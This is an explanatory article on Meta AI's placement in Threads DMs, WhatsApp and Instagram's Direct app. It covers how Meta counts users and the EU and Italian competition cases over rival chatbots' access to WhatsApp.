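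Most people who use ChatGPT open its app or website on purpose. Meta AI's monthly user total combines its use across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other places, including search bars. Someone looking for an old WhatsApp message might tap a suggested question and count as a user that month without meaning to talk to an AI. They count the same in Meta's total as someone who has a long conversation with the assistant every evening.

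Some newer figures are easy to mistake for counts of Meta AI users. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's separate personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Veiga also reported that 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp, but most of them may not have used Meta AI.

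Meta does not appear to have published any figure for Meta AI in Threads DMs. The July call came too soon after the launch to provide a useful one. Meta's count of weekly Threads DMs dates from May, before the assistant was added.

### Does placement change which assistant people use?

No one appears to have measured whether putting Meta AI in Threads or in Meta's larger apps makes people use ChatGPT or Gemini less.

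The best hint that placement matters is Zuckerberg's statement to investors that people use Meta AI most in WhatsApp. Meta AI has its own app, yet more people use it in one they already had. We don't know what they would have done without it. Some might have opened ChatGPT, and others might not have used an assistant at all.

The 60% rise in daily use is some evidence that placement isn't all that matters. Meta AI had already been in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for years when Meta gave it a better model in April 2026. But the rise doesn't show how much the model itself contributed, because Meta rebuilt the assistant at the same time and was also adding features, and interest in AI was growing generally.

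A proper test would give the assistant to a random half of Threads users and compare how often each half used every assistant, including rivals. Meta could easily assign the feature at random, but to measure use of ChatGPT it would need surveys or volunteers who let researchers record their app use. The gradual rollout in July could have allowed a rougher comparison between people who got the feature early and those who got it later.

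Researchers could also study WhatsApp, where Meta barred rival chatbots, let them back in for a fee, and then had to restore free access in Europe. They could compare how people's use of different assistants changed each time. The results would still be hard to apply to Threads, but they would be better evidence than user totals.

### The dispute over chatbots in WhatsApp

Competition authorities have had to judge the effect of placement without such a study. Their case began in Italy, where the national competition authority investigated Meta for a possible abuse of dominance because it had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. The legal blogger escadas recounts in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* that Meta then changed its terms to keep rival assistants off WhatsApp. The authority widened its investigation and imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that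 apply while a case continues.

The new terms concerned the WhatsApp for Business API, the interface companies use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. AI companies had used it to offer chatbots that people could message in the app. Meta banned general-purpose assistants from the interface on 15 October 2025, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

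The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. GDN Online reported that the investigation followed complaints from the developer of the Poke.com assistant, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish rival. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might need to intervene before the case ended. Meta let the rivals back in on 4 March but charged them a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice to the ban.

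On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. It found "at first sight" that Meta, through WhatsApp, had held a dominant position in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that it had abused that position by refusing other companies access to something it had developed for them and previously opened to them. If Meta disobeys, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

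Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. Meta argued that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. This is a fair objection to giving OpenAI free access, but a weaker answer to the small companies that complained. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Chan notes that she gave no details, so her claim is hard for outsiders to judge.

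Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that its fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta argued that rivals don't need WhatsApp, while telling investors around the same time that distribution gave it an advantage. These positions are compatible, because WhatsApp can be a very good way to reach people without being the only one. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users before Meta's ban. But a startup like Agentik can't count on people downloading its app the way OpenAI can, and the Commission was particularly concerned about smaller companies and new entrants.

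*Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Commission must now prove its case to a higher standard. The decisive questions are whether rivals can't do without access to WhatsApp and whether losing it would eliminate effective competition. Steptoe also notes that in 2001 a court suspended a similar interim order against IMS Health within a few months, and the Commission eventually withdrew the order.

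The order appears to still be in force in early December 2026. It can last until June 2029 or until the investigation ends, whichever comes first, and the investigation has no deadline. Meta's appeal appears to be undecided.

### Would the same reasoning apply to Threads?

The Commission's case would be much harder to make against Meta AI in Threads DMs. Many people in Europe rely on WhatsApp to talk to family and friends. Threads didn't exist in January 2023, the date from which the Commission considers Meta dominant, and it had no inbox in the EU until October 2025. Few people use that inbox heavily. A company with a rival assistant could hardly claim that it needs access to the inbox to compete.

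Meta also doesn't appear to have ever let other companies offer assistants in Threads DMs, whereas on WhatsApp it withdrew access that rivals already had. For Threads, the Commission would therefore have to argue that Meta must open a service it had always kept closed.

The original Italian complaint is closer to what Meta has done on Threads. It predated Meta's change of terms for rivals and concerned building Meta AI into an app people already used. An authority could argue that each addition of this kind helps Meta use its strength in messaging to win users for its assistant, even if Threads is small. It would still have to show that the Threads inbox makes a real difference to competition, and the lack of evidence on placement would be a serious problem.

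A case like the Commission's might not remove Meta AI from Threads even if it succeeded. The June order left the assistant in WhatsApp and required Meta to allow other assistants there too. A similar order for Threads would let people send the dog post to a rival chatbot in the same inbox.

### Direct, Instagram's separate messaging app

On 17 November 2026 Meta introduced Direct, a messaging app built around Instagram's DMs. Meta is testing the app in Turkey and Thailand, where people can sign up with an email address or phone number even if they don't use Instagram, according to Technopolis News' *Meta tests Direct, a standalone app for Instagram DMs* (2026). People who log in with an Instagram account see the same conversations in both apps.

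It is unclear whether Direct includes Meta AI. Technopolis News lists voice notes, stickers, drawing and short status updates among Direct's features but doesn't mention the assistant. The summary of Meta's *Introducing Direct* (2026) describes an app for chatting with friends and family. Instagram conversations carry over, so an existing chat with Meta AI might too, but Meta could leave it out.

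Direct probably doesn't change anything for Threads DMs. Threads has a separate inbox, and there is no sign that Meta plans to connect it to the new app. Meta added that inbox so that people could talk without leaving Threads, while Direct lets people keep their Instagram conversations without seeing the feed. Technopolis News points out that Meta can still count people who use Direct this way as active users.

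Meta may have other reasons for launching Direct. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches messaging app for teens*, sees it as an attempt to win younger users while Snapchat is struggling, and as a possible way to soften the effect of social media bans for teenagers. He adds that Meta launched a very similar app with the same name in 2017, and it didn't catch on. Meta hasn't said whether it will offer the new version in other countries.
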